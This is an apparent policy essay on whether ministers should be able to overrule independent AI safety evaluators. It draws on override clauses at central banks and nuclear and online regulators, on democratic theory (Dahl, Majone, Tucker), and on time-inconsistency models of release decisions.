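An independent review recommended in 2023 that Australia remove ministers' power to override monetary policy. According to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* (2024) to a Senate inquiry, the reviewers argued that the power put the independence of monetary policy at risk and that countries whose governments had intervened in monetary policy had ended up with higher inflation. The government accepted the advice and introduced a bill that would have removed the power.

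A former Reserve Bank governor and a former Treasurer both resisted the proposal. According to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, the former governor, Ian Macfarlane, argued that the procedure was so politically demanding that governments would use it only in extreme cases. He warned that if Parliament repealed it, a government facing a crisis would resort to "hastily put together legislation". Canada's bill to remove Coyne is a good example of what he feared. The former Treasurer, Peter Costello, had similar concerns.

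The Australia Institute, a think tank, also wanted to keep the clause. In Grudnoff (2024), *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)*, it argued that the procedure gives the elected government the final say and shows voters whom to blame. Its director, Richard Denniss, thought that repealing the clause could even make the Bank less independent, because ministers without an open procedure might press board members in private.

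Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, replied that Parliament would still be able to overrule the Bank by passing a law. He objected to a power that belonged mainly to the executive and set ministers directly against the central bank. The panel also argued that comparable countries had no such power, and a Treasury official named Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union. But the list omitted Britain and Canada, which have such a power and are at least as comparable.

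AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reported that the government had agreed to keep the power in a deal with the Greens, after offering the opposition the same concession. The Greens had earlier wanted the government to use the power to force a cut in interest rates, but it refused. The reforms, which kept the power, passed the Senate on 28 November 2024. The Australian Treasury's *New laws to strengthen and modernise the Reserve Bank pass the Senate* (2024) said they would reinforce the Bank's independence and did not mention that the override remained.

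### New Zealand: changing the goal for a year

New Zealand designed its power differently. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* let the government order the central bank's monetary policy committee to pursue a different economic objective for up to 12 months. The committee, not ministers, would still choose the interest rate that best served the new objective. New Zealand has since replaced the whole statute, so the Australian official who told senators in 2024 that New Zealand had no override was either describing the replacement or overlooking the power.

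The closest recorded case is from 2021, when the government used a related power to replace the committee's remit, the document that sets out how it should pursue its objectives. *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021) recorded the government's policy of supporting "more sustainable house prices". The committee kept its existing objectives of stable prices and maximum sustainable employment. The order took effect on 1 March 2021 and was due to expire on 13 February 2024 (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2021).

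A later government wanted the committee to concentrate on inflation, and in 2023 it introduced a bill to remove the employment objective from the Act, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. It didn't use a temporary override either. A government with a majority in Parliament can often change the rules permanently, which makes a 12-month exception less useful.

### Nuclear safety: no directions about particular cases

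The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, has stronger protection than any of these central banks. Section 92 of the Energy Act 2013, in *Part 3 Nuclear Regulation*, lets the Secretary of State direct the ONR on how it exercises its functions. The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) give the example of ordering a review of site licence conditions. But an ordinary direction must not concern "the exercise of a regulatory function in a particular case".

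The one exception is that, in exceptional circumstances relating to national security, the minister may give a direction about a particular case, but only for nuclear security purposes, such as protecting a site from sabotage. A minister who thought the ONR was too strict about a reactor's cooling system could not use this power. The minister must lay the direction before Parliament. If publishing it would harm national security, Parliament must at least receive a memorandum stating that the direction exists and when the minister gave it.

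The rules for the oil and gas regulator give ministers more freedom. The section headed *Directions*, as enacted, allowed a minister to intervene in a particular case on general public-interest grounds in exceptional circumstances. Parliament evidently thought nuclear safety needed firmer protection from ministers.

The UK government must also report to Parliament each year on its use of powers over the ONR. The *Annual report to Parliament on the use of powers under Part 3* (2024) states that the energy secretary used none in the year to March 2024. The *Annual Report to Parliament on the exercise of powers under Part 3* (2025) lists appointments and routine paperwork for the following year, but no directions.

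Ministers have nevertheless put heavy pressure on the ONR. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's strategic steer to the nuclear sector* (2025), Keir Starmer told regulators to choose faster methods when they protected people equally well, and to stop practices that added cost without clear benefit. He also promised to respect the independence of individual decisions.

The UK government went further in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). Ministers planned to give the ONR a statutory objective to support growth, climate and national security goals. They also objected to the ONR's guidance, which sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. An expert panel would clarify how regulators should define acceptable risk, and the government promised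 "additional action" if the outcome fell short of what it wanted.

These changes could make it easier to approve many reactors without a direction about any of them. The government published its reasons, but counting directions would not measure how much influence ministers have over the ONR. ONR (2026) reported that its sponsorship would also move on 1 August 2026 from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department, which wants new reactors built.

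### Online safety and financial rules

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, writes codes of practice that tell online services how to meet their duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. Under section 44, a Secretary of State can direct Ofcom to change a draft code for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. The government first proposed a much wider ground, "reasons of public policy", which critics feared would let ministers interfere for almost any reason.

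The minister must normally give reasons for a direction under section 44, and cannot use one to order Ofcom to recommend a particular measure. Both Houses must approve a code that Ofcom has changed in response to a direction. The power therefore affects general rules before they take effect, and a minister cannot use it to clear an individual company that Ofcom is investigating. Ofcom's first codes on illegal content and on protecting children came into force in 2025 without any such direction.

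In 2022 the Treasury planned a similar power over the bodies that regulate banks and financial markets. It would have let ministers direct a regulator to make, change or withdraw rules on matters of significant public interest. The press often called this a "call-in power", though the regulator would still have written the rules. The government argued that many rule-making powers were passing from the European Union to regulators after Brexit, and that elected politicians needed some control over how regulators used these powers.

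Senior Bank of England officials warned that the power would weaken the regulators' independence and damage London's reputation as a financial centre. In November 2022 the government dropped the plan, saying that other measures in its financial services bill were enough. These included an objective to support growth and competitiveness, and a power for the Treasury to require regulators to review their rules. The timing probably mattered too, because the government's unfunded tax cuts had sharply raised its borrowing costs two months earlier, making this a bad moment to appear hostile to independent institutions.

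The table sets out the terms of the clauses that became law.

| Clause | Who acts | Ground | Publicity | Time limit | Parliament's role | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, s 19 | Treasury, after consulting the governor | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Order laid before Parliament | 3 months | Both Houses must approve within 28 days | None |
| Reserve Bank of Australia, s 11 | Governor-General, on government advice | Unresolved disagreement over policy | Order and both sides' statements | None | Receives the documents within 15 sitting days | None |
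| Bank of Canada, s 14 | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Unresolved disagreement over policy | Immediate publication | Set in the directive | Receives the directive within 15 days | None by 2022; considered at least once |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2018 text | Governor-General, on the minister's advice | Government wants a different economic objective | Order in Council | 12 months | No vote beforehand | None known; a related power used in 2021 |
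| ONR, s 92, particular cases | Secretary of State | Exceptional circumstances relating to national security | Direction, or only its existence and date | None | Receives the direction or a memorandum | None listed for April 2023 to March 2025 |
| Ofcom, s 44 | Secretary of State | Exceptional reasons on four listed subjects | Reasons normally given | None | Both Houses must approve the changed code | None for the codes in force from 2025 |

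Only the British clauses are reserve powers in the strict sense, because they require exceptional circumstances. In Australia and Canada, an ordinary disagreement is enough for the government to use its power.

### Harmless clauses or silent threats?

Governments rarely use these powers, possibly because using them would be very damaging politically. A Treasurer who overruled the Reserve Bank of Australia would have to publish the Bank's objections and take the blame for any inflation that followed. If that is the reason, the central bank can ignore the clause in normal times, and the government can still use it in a disaster.

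The opposite reading is that central banks give ministers what they want to avoid an override. If the threat of an override worked perfectly, ministers would never need to use the power. Tax Research UK's *Bank of England independence is just a charade* (2020) argues that section 19 leaves the Bank independent only as long as it does what the Treasury wants.

British history gives this argument some support. The Treasury is not known to have used its 1946 power to issue a formal direction on interest rates, yet the chancellor had the final say over them for most of the following half-century. Everyone accepted this, so no direction was necessary. The number of directions was therefore a very poor measure of the Bank of England's independence.

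More recent events fit the harmless reading better. The Bank of England raised its main rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and kept it there until after the July 2024 general election. A government facing defeat would surely have preferred an earlier cut. In Australia, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, complained in September 2024 that rate rises were "smashing the economy", but the Reserve Bank did not cut rates until February 2025. If these banks feared an override, the fear was too weak to get ministers the rates they wanted. It could still have had a smaller effect that nobody outside the meetings would know about, such as making one rise a quarter of a point smaller.

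Indices of legal independence can't isolate the effect of an override because they combine many features of the law, including how governments choose governors. Their rankings also differ. Chant reproduces an index for 2013 in which Britain (0.58) and Canada (0.48) rank above the United States (0.40), which has no override clause. A different index, for 2003, scores Britain and Canada at 0.38 each for political independence and the United States at 0.63.

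Job security probably helps to explain why the threat seems weak. The governor of Australia's central bank serves a fixed term of up to seven years, "subject to good behaviour". A governor who disagrees with the Treasurer can refuse to give way, let the government issue its order, and stay in the job. If a government could dismiss the head of an AI evaluator in four days, as happened to CAISI's director in April 2026, that person would have much more reason to give way early. The same override clause could therefore be fairly harmless at a central bank but powerful at an evaluator whose head lacks this protection.

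Governments also have easier ways to get the results they want than using a reserve power. Britain's Treasury sets the inflation target, New Zealand's government changed its committee's remit and later the law, and British ministers have put pressure on nuclear regulation through policy papers. By Denniss's argument, however, an open override might make private pressure less tempting. This is plausible, but the record cannot confirm it because successful private pressure rarely becomes public.

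### Interest rates and model weights

The central bank clauses let ministers replace a policy, such as the level of interest rates, but not change the inflation figures. For AI evaluations, they are precedents for overruling a decision, or perhaps a verdict that depends on a political standard, but they don't support a power to rewrite findings.

Outsiders can also check a central bank's work more easily than an AI evaluator's. Economists have access to most of the same data, and the Bank of England's committee normally sets rates eight times a year, so evidence about its judgement builds up quickly. An evaluator may have tested a model that nobody else can use, using methods it has to keep secret. If a minister overruled it and published both sides' statements, as in Australia, voters might not be able to tell who was right.

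Waiting to see whether an attack happens would not help much either. In the imaginary bioweapons case, releasing the model raises the expected number of attacks from 0.008 to 0.02 a year. Even if the evaluator's estimate is correct, there is about an 82% chance that no attack occurs in the ten years after release. The minister would probably appear to have been right, and the next minister might find it easier to overrule a warning.

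The biggest difference is that a central bank can change an interest rate at its next meeting, whereas neither the developer nor the government can get back every copy of an AI model once its weights are published. A bad rate decision may still bankrupt firms and put people out of work, but the bank can limit further damage. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it and try to remove its safeguards.

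Suppose a minister used a clause like section 19 to permit the release of the imaginary model for three months. If the developer kept the model on its own computers and withdrew it when the order lapsed, the order would add about 0.003 expected attacks. If the developer published the weights, the model would continue to add 0.012 expected attacks per year after the order lapsed. Over ten years that would total 0.12, forty times as many, assuming the number of groups and the defences against them stayed the same. Parliament might vote against the order within 28 days, but by then thousands of people could have the weights.

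The British clause would work much better if a minister wanted to block a model that the evaluator had passed. The developer and its customers would lose up to three months, which could be expensive, but the release could go ahead when the order lapsed. A hosted model, which users reach through the developer's computers, falls between these cases. The company can switch it off, as Anthropic did for some users in June 2026, but users would keep any dangerous knowledge they had already gained from it, such as how to produce a poison.

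Nuclear safety is a closer comparison to AI evaluation than monetary policy is, because serious accidents are rare, the damage can last for decades, and most voters can't check the engineering. British law lets ministers influence the general approach of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) but not overrule its safety judgement about a particular reactor. However, the ONR has decades of engineering standards to apply, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure uplift.

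## The argument from democratic control

Lawmakers who let ministers overrule a central bank or a regulator usually appeal to democracy. Applied to AI evaluators, their argument runs like this:

1. Releasing a dangerous model means accepting a risk on the public's behalf, and that is a political choice.
2. Political choices belong to people whom voters can remove.
3. Voters cannot remove evaluators.
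4. Therefore elected politicians must have the last word on whether a model is safe enough to release.

The three premises are mostly sound, though each needs a qualification. The conclusion is acceptable as it stands, but it doesn't show that a minister needs an override power, because legislators are elected politicians too.

### Accepting a risk for other people

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, tested the first premise on nuclear weapons. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Chile, Dahl (1985) concluded that experts had no special authority on the subject, even though it seemed the strongest case for guardianship, Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should govern. Few subjects are so technical, and none could affect more people. But whether a risk is acceptable depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, how likely each one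 is, and whether one would rather aim for the best outcome or avoid the worst. Experts may know more about the likelihoods, but their training doesn't help with the other two judgements.

Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies for preventing nuclear war. The first has a good chance of preventing it indefinitely, but if it fails, nearly everyone in the United States dies. The second is much less likely to prevent a war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl thought there could be no "expert" answer to this question. He also cited an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the experimenters reworded the same two options, most people chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as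 often as naive ones.

The premise is therefore right about standards, such as how much extra risk a country should accept for the sake of a useful model, but less convincing about individual verdicts. If Parliament has already set the limit and the level of caution, failing a model is about as political as finding that a driver broke the speed limit. The evaluator has a political choice to make only if the legislature has left the standard vague, so the democratic case for an override is strongest then.

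### What democracies can safely delegate

Dahl's later book, *On Democracy* (1998), is the usual source for the second premise. Dahl quotes an old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and compares them to a physician, who may know far better than the patient what the illness is and how to treat it but doesn't decide whether the patient has the treatment.

This is an argument against rule by experts, and Dahl did not extend it to every expert who makes binding decisions. He accepted that governments must delegate some decisions, and in the Chilean lecture he distinguished delegating authority from giving it away for good. The people can take back authority they have delegated, but they could recover power from Plato's guardians only by revolution. An evaluator created by statute is not a guardian in this sense, even if no minister can overrule it, because another statute can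 abolish it. Dahl wrote that how to rely on experts and stay democratic was a serious problem, but one he would "have to ignore" in that book.

The regulation scholar Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, doubted that expertise alone explains why politicians create independent agencies, since legislators write very detailed tax law and ministries can hire their own experts. He thought the main reason was that voters, companies and foreign governments don't trust politicians to stick to a policy after the next election. But politicians can't transfer their legitimacy to an agency along with their powers, so the agency has to earn its own, for example by keeping to a narrow task, giving reasons and submitting to the courts.

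An agency with a narrow task can cause problems outside it. An environmental rule may destroy jobs, and a merger decision may upset a country's industrial policy. When such side effects are large, Majone wrote, they create value conflicts "which only electorally accountable policy-makers should resolve". He defended independent agencies, but for this reason he wanted politicians to be able to overrule them, by a known procedure that was "neither too easy nor too difficult". An agency is not really independent if a minister can overrule it without consequence, but people may stop accepting its authority if overruling it is nearly impossible.

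Majone's example of a good procedure is German merger control. The Federal Cartel Office can block a merger that would harm competition. The companies may then apply to the economics minister, who must get the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission, before deciding whether the benefits to the whole economy outweigh that harm. Ministers rarely use this power, but one used it to let Daimler-Benz take over the aerospace company MBB. The minister can approve a merger without claiming that it is good for competition. Under a similar procedure, a minister could allow the release of a dangerous AI model without changing the evaluator's account of the danger.

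### Does AI safety meet Tucker's conditions?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is stricter than Majone about what politicians may hand over. His essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that expertise cannot justify protecting a body from politicians, because the experts could simply publish their advice and leave the decision to someone elected. AISI works roughly like this today. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) allows politicians to delegate a decision to an insulated body only if the public broadly agrees on the purpose, politicians would struggle to keep their promises about it, and the body won't have to make big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses. The legislature must also set a clear goal, after public debate, that outsiders can monitor.

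Tucker contrasts financial stability, which has wide support as a goal, with environmental policy, where the public is split. AI safety includes goals of both kinds. Hardly anyone wants chatbots to help people make biological weapons, but whether governments should slow the development of more capable AI is much more divisive.

An evaluator will find it harder to avoid choosing winners and losers. When it blocks a model, it also withholds it from the hospitals and small firms that would have used it. If the evaluator could allow a limited release, it would have to choose who got the model first, which is the kind of distributional choice Tucker reserves for politicians. A body that only applied a fixed limit on risk would make fewer such choices.

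Tucker's demand for a goal that people can monitor is the hardest to meet. A central bank that misses its inflation target soon has to explain itself, but catastrophes are too rare to expose a bad evaluator so quickly. Suppose the law allows AI models together to add no more than 0.01 attacks a year, and a careless evaluator passes models that add 0.05, five times the limit. The chance that these models cause no attack during a five-year parliament is still 78%, and MPs would probably conclude that the evaluator was doing well.

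Tucker saw a similar defect in bank supervision. Supervisors insist they can't publish a bank's condition, and their objectives are usually vague, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. He called this a "trust us" regime and thought it inconsistent with democratic values. An AI evaluator that used secret tests to look for "unacceptable" risks would deserve the same criticism.

Tucker's remedy for financial stability may be useful here. Nobody had proposed a goal for managing the credit cycle that outsiders could monitor, so he suggested a standard of resilience. The financial system should keep providing its core services under stressed conditions, and politicians should decide how resilient it has to be. A legislature could write a comparable rule for AI safeguards, for example that ten skilled attackers working for 200 hours must fail to get usable instructions for a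 nerve agent. A different team could repeat the test, so MPs could check compliance before anyone was hurt. Such a rule would be far easier to monitor than a requirement that a model be "safe", but it would measure the strength of the safeguards and not the harm that follows when they fail. Developers might also learn to pass the test without making the model much safer.

AI safety as a whole does not currently meet Tucker's conditions, though some parts of it could. A legislature that followed his advice might give an evaluator the final verdict on safeguards against weapons misuse, where the legislature can specify a test. On loss of control, where nobody yet knows what to measure, it might ask only for published advice, which politicians would not need a power to override.

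### Can voters remove the minister?

The fact that voters cannot dismiss AISI's scientists matters to the argument only if voters have much more control over the minister who would overrule those scientists. On a subject like AI evaluation, they may have very little. They choose a government every four or five years for many reasons, and one model's release will rarely be among them. Presidents often say that an election gave them a mandate for a particular policy, but Dahl, in a lecture, called this claim a myth. President Trump, who is in his second term, cannot stand for re-election. In Britain, some ministers are unelected members of the House of Lords, and voters can remove them only by removing the whole government.

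Secrecy weakens voters' control further. In 1953 Dahl wrote that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" on atomic energy. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes the essay as a product of a time when secrecy and urgency preoccupied such writers. Thirty years later, Dahl repeated a story about the case holding the codes an American president would use to order a nuclear strike. The official in charge of the case from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's recalled that no new president had received more than one briefing on its contents, although they changed constantly. Dahl told the story to show that experts make mistakes, but it also shows that an elected leader can hold the power to order a nuclear strike and give it little attention.

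Democracy is also more than majority rule. The chapter *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* points out that independent public bodies can check corruption and abuses of power, and protect minorities. Voters need information about the government from a source it doesn't control, and an evaluator's findings could be one. If a minister overrules a verdict openly, voters learn of the disagreement and can hold it against the government. They can't do that if the override is secret, so the argument from democratic control supports only an override that the minister has to announce.

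### The last word without the minister

Even with these qualifications, the argument establishes only that somebody elected should have the last word, and that could be the legislature rather than a minister. In Majone's 1998 account, Germany's central bank was famously independent, but a majority in parliament could change the 1957 law on which its independence rested. The European Central Bank's status is much harder to change, because doing so usually requires every member state to agree to amend a treaty. Majone thought the bank's democratic deficit was already becoming a serious issue.

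An AI law could follow the older German pattern. The evaluator's verdicts would bind ministers, while Parliament could change the standard, exempt a particular model by passing an Act, or abolish the evaluator. Tucker gives legislatures a similar role in deciding whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement. According to *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of his book, politicians should also plan how to monitor an independent body, and object publicly and explicitly if they think it is failing.

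The obvious objection to giving the legislature the last word is speed. If an ally under cyberattack needs a model that has failed its evaluation, a minister can act within hours. Legislatures can sometimes move quickly too. In April 2025 the British Parliament returned from recess on a Saturday and passed a law that same day to keep a steelworks running. Tucker notes that the US Congress has much more difficulty passing laws, so giving it the last word might in practice leave the decision with the evaluator. For emergencies, Tucker advises deciding in advance what will happen when a crisis takes an independent body to the limit of its powers, for instance by letting elected politicians extend those powers for a short time.

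Even in Britain, where a government with a large majority can usually get its bills through, it would have to argue for the exemption in public. It might also lose, as Canada's government did when the Senate refused to remove James Coyne from the central bank. Classified evidence is a more serious difficulty, because ministers can't show it to several hundred MPs. Parliaments already let small committees see secret intelligence, and one of these could examine the evidence before the vote, though other members would have to trust its judgement.

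### The argument from evaluators' mistakes

Some supporters of an override care more about getting better decisions than about who has the right to make them. Evaluators make mistakes that a minister could correct. Whether an override improves decisions overall also depends on how many correct verdicts the minister overturns.

Suppose an evaluator gives 100 verdicts, of which 10 are wrong. A minister reviews them all and corrects five of the wrong ones. If the minister also overturns five of the 90 right ones, the number of mistakes is back to 10. The override reduces the number of mistakes only if the minister overturns fewer than five of the 90 right verdicts, or fewer than 1 in 18.

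Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong verdicts that the minister corrects, and *s* the share of right verdicts that the minister overturns. The override reduces the number of mistakes when *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*). If the evaluator gets 30 verdicts in 100 wrong, a minister who corrects half of them can overturn up to one in five of the right ones and still reduce mistakes. If the evaluator gets only two in 100 wrong, a minister who corrects half of them must overturn fewer than 1 in 98 of the right ones. An override is therefore most useful while the science is immature, and it becomes more dangerous as the evaluator improves.

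The minister's interventions do net good only if more than half of them are right. Since nine verdicts in ten are already correct, the minister needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to appear when a verdict is wrong as when it is right. A complaint from the developer is far too weak, because developers complain about correct verdicts too. Proof that the testers had examined an outdated version of the model would be enough, but in that case the minister could send the verdict back, and any competent evaluator would repeat the test.

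Ministers can also interfere with verdicts for bad reasons. Majone mentions that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, resigned allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

So far the calculation has treated all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that blocking a safe model does one unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does nine. The evaluator fails 40 models, eight of which are safe, and passes 60, two of which are dangerous. A minister who only overrides failures, and releases four of the eight safe models, prevents four units of harm. Releasing just one of the 32 dangerous models as well would do nine units of harm, more than the four prevented. A minister who only overrides passes, and blocks one of the two dangerous models, prevents nine units of harm. That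 minister could also wrongly block eight of the 58 safe models and still prevent more harm than they caused.

People who expect a great deal from AI may reverse the weights. If blocking a safe model is twice as bad as releasing a dangerous one, a minister whose overrides release four safe models and seven dangerous ones gains eight units and loses only seven. Elected politicians should choose the weights, but they can do so before the tests. If the evaluator has already applied those weights, a minister who looks at the same evidence has nothing to add.

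To justify an override, a minister must know something that the evaluator doesn't. Secret intelligence is the usual example, but a minister can share it with evaluators who have security clearances and ask for a new estimate. Foreign policy and economic need are different because they don't show that the evaluator misjudged the danger. An ally may need the model to defend its power grid, or a hospital system may depend on an older model that its developer is about to withdraw. Majone left side effects of this kind to elected politicians, and they are the best reason for a minister to overrule the consequence of a verdict without changing the verdict itself.

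### Ottawa and Westminster

Canada debated ministerial control of AI regulation for more than two years. The government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in June 2022, would have set rules for "high-impact" AI systems. *A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada* (2023), by the law firm Fasken, explained that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry would enforce most of these rules, supported by a new AI and Data Commissioner. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022), a Canadian research centre, the minister would designate a senior public servant as commissioner. The commissioner would have had no separate authority, so the minister would not have needed a power to override the commissioner's decisions.

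Critics objected that the minister's department was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. For this reason, a witness quoted in Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* wanted Parliament to appoint the commissioner. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #96 for Industry, Science and Technology*, MP Brian Masse asked a panel of lawyers whether the commissioner should resemble the Auditor General, "outside of the political influence of the minister". David Young answered "absolutely", and Alexander Jarvie said some independence from the ministry was imperative.

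The comparison with an auditor would suit a body that produces findings, because an auditor general examines and reports but leaves ministers to act. Some of the critics wanted a commissioner with more power. Christelle Tessono, a policy researcher, told the committee, according to openparliament.ca, that the cabinet should appoint the commissioner, who should be able to audit companies, impose penalties and propose regulations. Tessono also thought enforcement should include the power to recall AI systems. A commissioner with all these powers would be making decisions, and voters could fairly ask who answers for those decisions.

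Critics also made democratic arguments. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, called the Act "an affront to Parliamentary sovereignty" because he thought it would let the executive make law by regulation, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told*. In November 2023 the minister offered amendments, including one meant to clarify and strengthen the commissioner's role (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023). The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government's later privacy bill contains no comparable AI law, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

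On 4 June 2026 the British House of Lords held a short debate on the case for legislation to create an AI authority. It was opened by Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has sponsored a private member's bill to create one. The speakers disagreed mainly about whether to have a single regulator (Hansard, 2026). Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, preferred one, while Lord Harper and Lord Markham wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields. Lord Young warned that red tape would favour big companies. Even Markham thought everyone agreed that some controls were needed, for instance on dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. Lord Clement-Jones cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which found that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. This complicates the argument from democratic control, since voters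 may not want a minister in charge, though the figure doesn't show whether they would let a minister overrule the regulator.

Lord Tarassenko came closest to addressing ministerial override. He warned that a future government with Trump's view of AI could close AISI or change its purpose overnight, and he had drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body that tests models and advises both the government and Parliament. But he would have left the power to act with politicians. AISI would advise on whether an AI designed by other AIs was safe to use, and the government could ban it, if necessary with "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend Acts of Parliament by order. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised AISI and promised it funding, but did not offer to make it a statutory body.

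The campaign group ControlAI would give the experts much more power. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into an "independent AI regulator" under AISI's then parent department. Developers would need a licence to train any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An AI Security Board would set the licensing thresholds and could order a developer to shut a model down. The proposal would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. It does not mention a ministerial override, and a regulator under a department might be less independent than its name suggests.

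Tucker's conditions would divide this work differently. Parliament would have to decide whether to ban superintelligent AI, because that is about as large a choice of values as a country could make. The Board could then judge whether a particular model broke the ban, but only if Parliament had defined superintelligence clearly enough for someone outside the Board to check its judgement.

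## The argument from predictability

Letting a minister overrule an evaluator may lead to more dangerous models, even if the minister is honest and has the voters' support. Developers decide how much to spend on safeguards long before anyone tests the model, based partly on what they expect the government to do if the model fails. If they expect a minister to approve it anyway, they have less reason to spend the money.

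### Promises that are tempting to break

Economists call this kind of problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams. Even if the government announces that it will never build the dams, people know it will change its mind when there are houses to save. They build anyway, and army engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

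Governments face the same temptation with patents. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would gain if any company could copy it. But a government that cancelled patents for this reason would soon have few new drugs, so patent law fixes the length of protection in advance.

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Firms and workers agree wages ahead of time, so an unexpected rise in prices makes labour cheaper and reduces unemployment for a while. A government is therefore tempted to create slightly more inflation than people expect. But people come to expect it and ask for higher wages, so the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. This can happen even if policymakers understand the economy perfectly, share the public's goals and think about the distant future. It happens because nothing makes future policymakers consider how forecasts of their behaviour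 affect what people do now. According to Nobel Prize (2004), the background paper for the economics prize that Kydland and Prescott won, many policy decisions have this problem.

Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* extends the idea to bank regulation. A government may promise never to rescue a failing bank, but when one is about to collapse, a rescue often seems less harmful than letting it fail. Banks that expect to be rescued take bigger risks.

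An AI developer could reason like the bank. Suppose a new model would bring the public a benefit of 5, in arbitrary units, and carries a risk of 4 without good safeguards or 1 with them. If a minister can decide on release after the model is built, releasing it without safeguards is still worthwhile, because 5 − 4 = 1 is better than nothing. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards to save money, so the public gains 1. If the minister can't release a model that has failed its evaluation, the developer builds the safeguards and the public gains 5 − 1 = 4, so the minister does better, by the minister's own standards, without the power to override.

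This works only if the developer knows how to build the safeguards. If nobody does, a binding verdict keeps the model off the market and the public gains 0 when it could have gained 1.

### A strict governor and a costly override

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments remedy the inflation problem by appointing a central bank governor who dislikes inflation more than they do. Such a governor is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so people expect lower inflation. But in a severe recession, the governor does too little to help the unemployed.

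Susanne Lohmann, a political economist, added an override to this arrangement in 1992. The government appoints a strict governor but can overrule the governor's decision at a cost. In slightly simplified notation, the government wants to keep this loss as small as possible:

*L* = *aπ*² + (*y* − *k*)² + *δc*

Here *π* is inflation and *a* is the weight the government puts on avoiding it. Output relative to its normal level is *y*, and the government wants it to be *k* above normal. The penalty for an override is *c*, and *δ* is 1 if the government overrides the bank and 0 if it doesn't. The governor has the same goals but gives inflation a weight of *b*, which is larger than *a*. Output rises with unexpected inflation and falls in a recession, so *y* = *π* − *e* − *u*, where *e* is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages and *u* is the size of any recession that has hit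 since.

The order of events matters. The government first appoints the governor, people agree wages, a recession may hit, the bank chooses inflation, and the government then decides whether to overrule it.

The government's preferred inflation rate works out to (*e* + *u* + *k*) / (1 + *a*), and the governor's is the same with *b* in place of *a*. Let *a* be 1, *b* be 4 and *k* be 2. If the government sets the rate, people expect inflation of 2%, because that is the only rate at which their forecast is right on average. If the strict governor sets it, they expect 0.5%. Average output is the same in both cases.

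Now suppose an override adds 8 to the government's loss, and keep expected inflation at 0.5%. In a normal year the governor chooses 0.5%. The government would prefer 1.25%, but switching would reduce its loss by only about 1, so it doesn't override. Then a recession hits with *u* = 7.5. The governor would choose 2% and the government 5%. The government's loss would be 68 at 2% and 50 at 5%, so switching would reduce its loss by 18, more than the 8 that an override adds. The governor knows this and sets inflation at 3%. The government's loss is then 58, and switching to 5% would reduce it by exactly 8, so the government no longer has a reason to override.

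The governor therefore yields in extreme cases, just enough to avoid an override, so the government never uses its power. People know that the governor will yield in a bad enough recession, so they expect slightly more inflation than they would if nobody could overrule the governor. Lohmann found that the override is worth having despite this. In her model, the best arrangement is a governor who is stricter than the government, though not infinitely so, and an override that carries some penalty for the government, but not a prohibitive one.

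### Translating the model to AI evaluation

In an illustrative example, an evaluator whose mandate covers only danger blocks a model with a risk of 4. The minister also counts the model's benefit, so the minister's gain from releasing it is the benefit minus 4. Overriding the evaluator reduces that gain by 3, perhaps because the minister has to defend the override in Parliament.

If the benefit is 5, the minister would gain 1 and lose 3 by overriding the verdict, so it stands. The developer could predict this and had good reason to build the safeguards.

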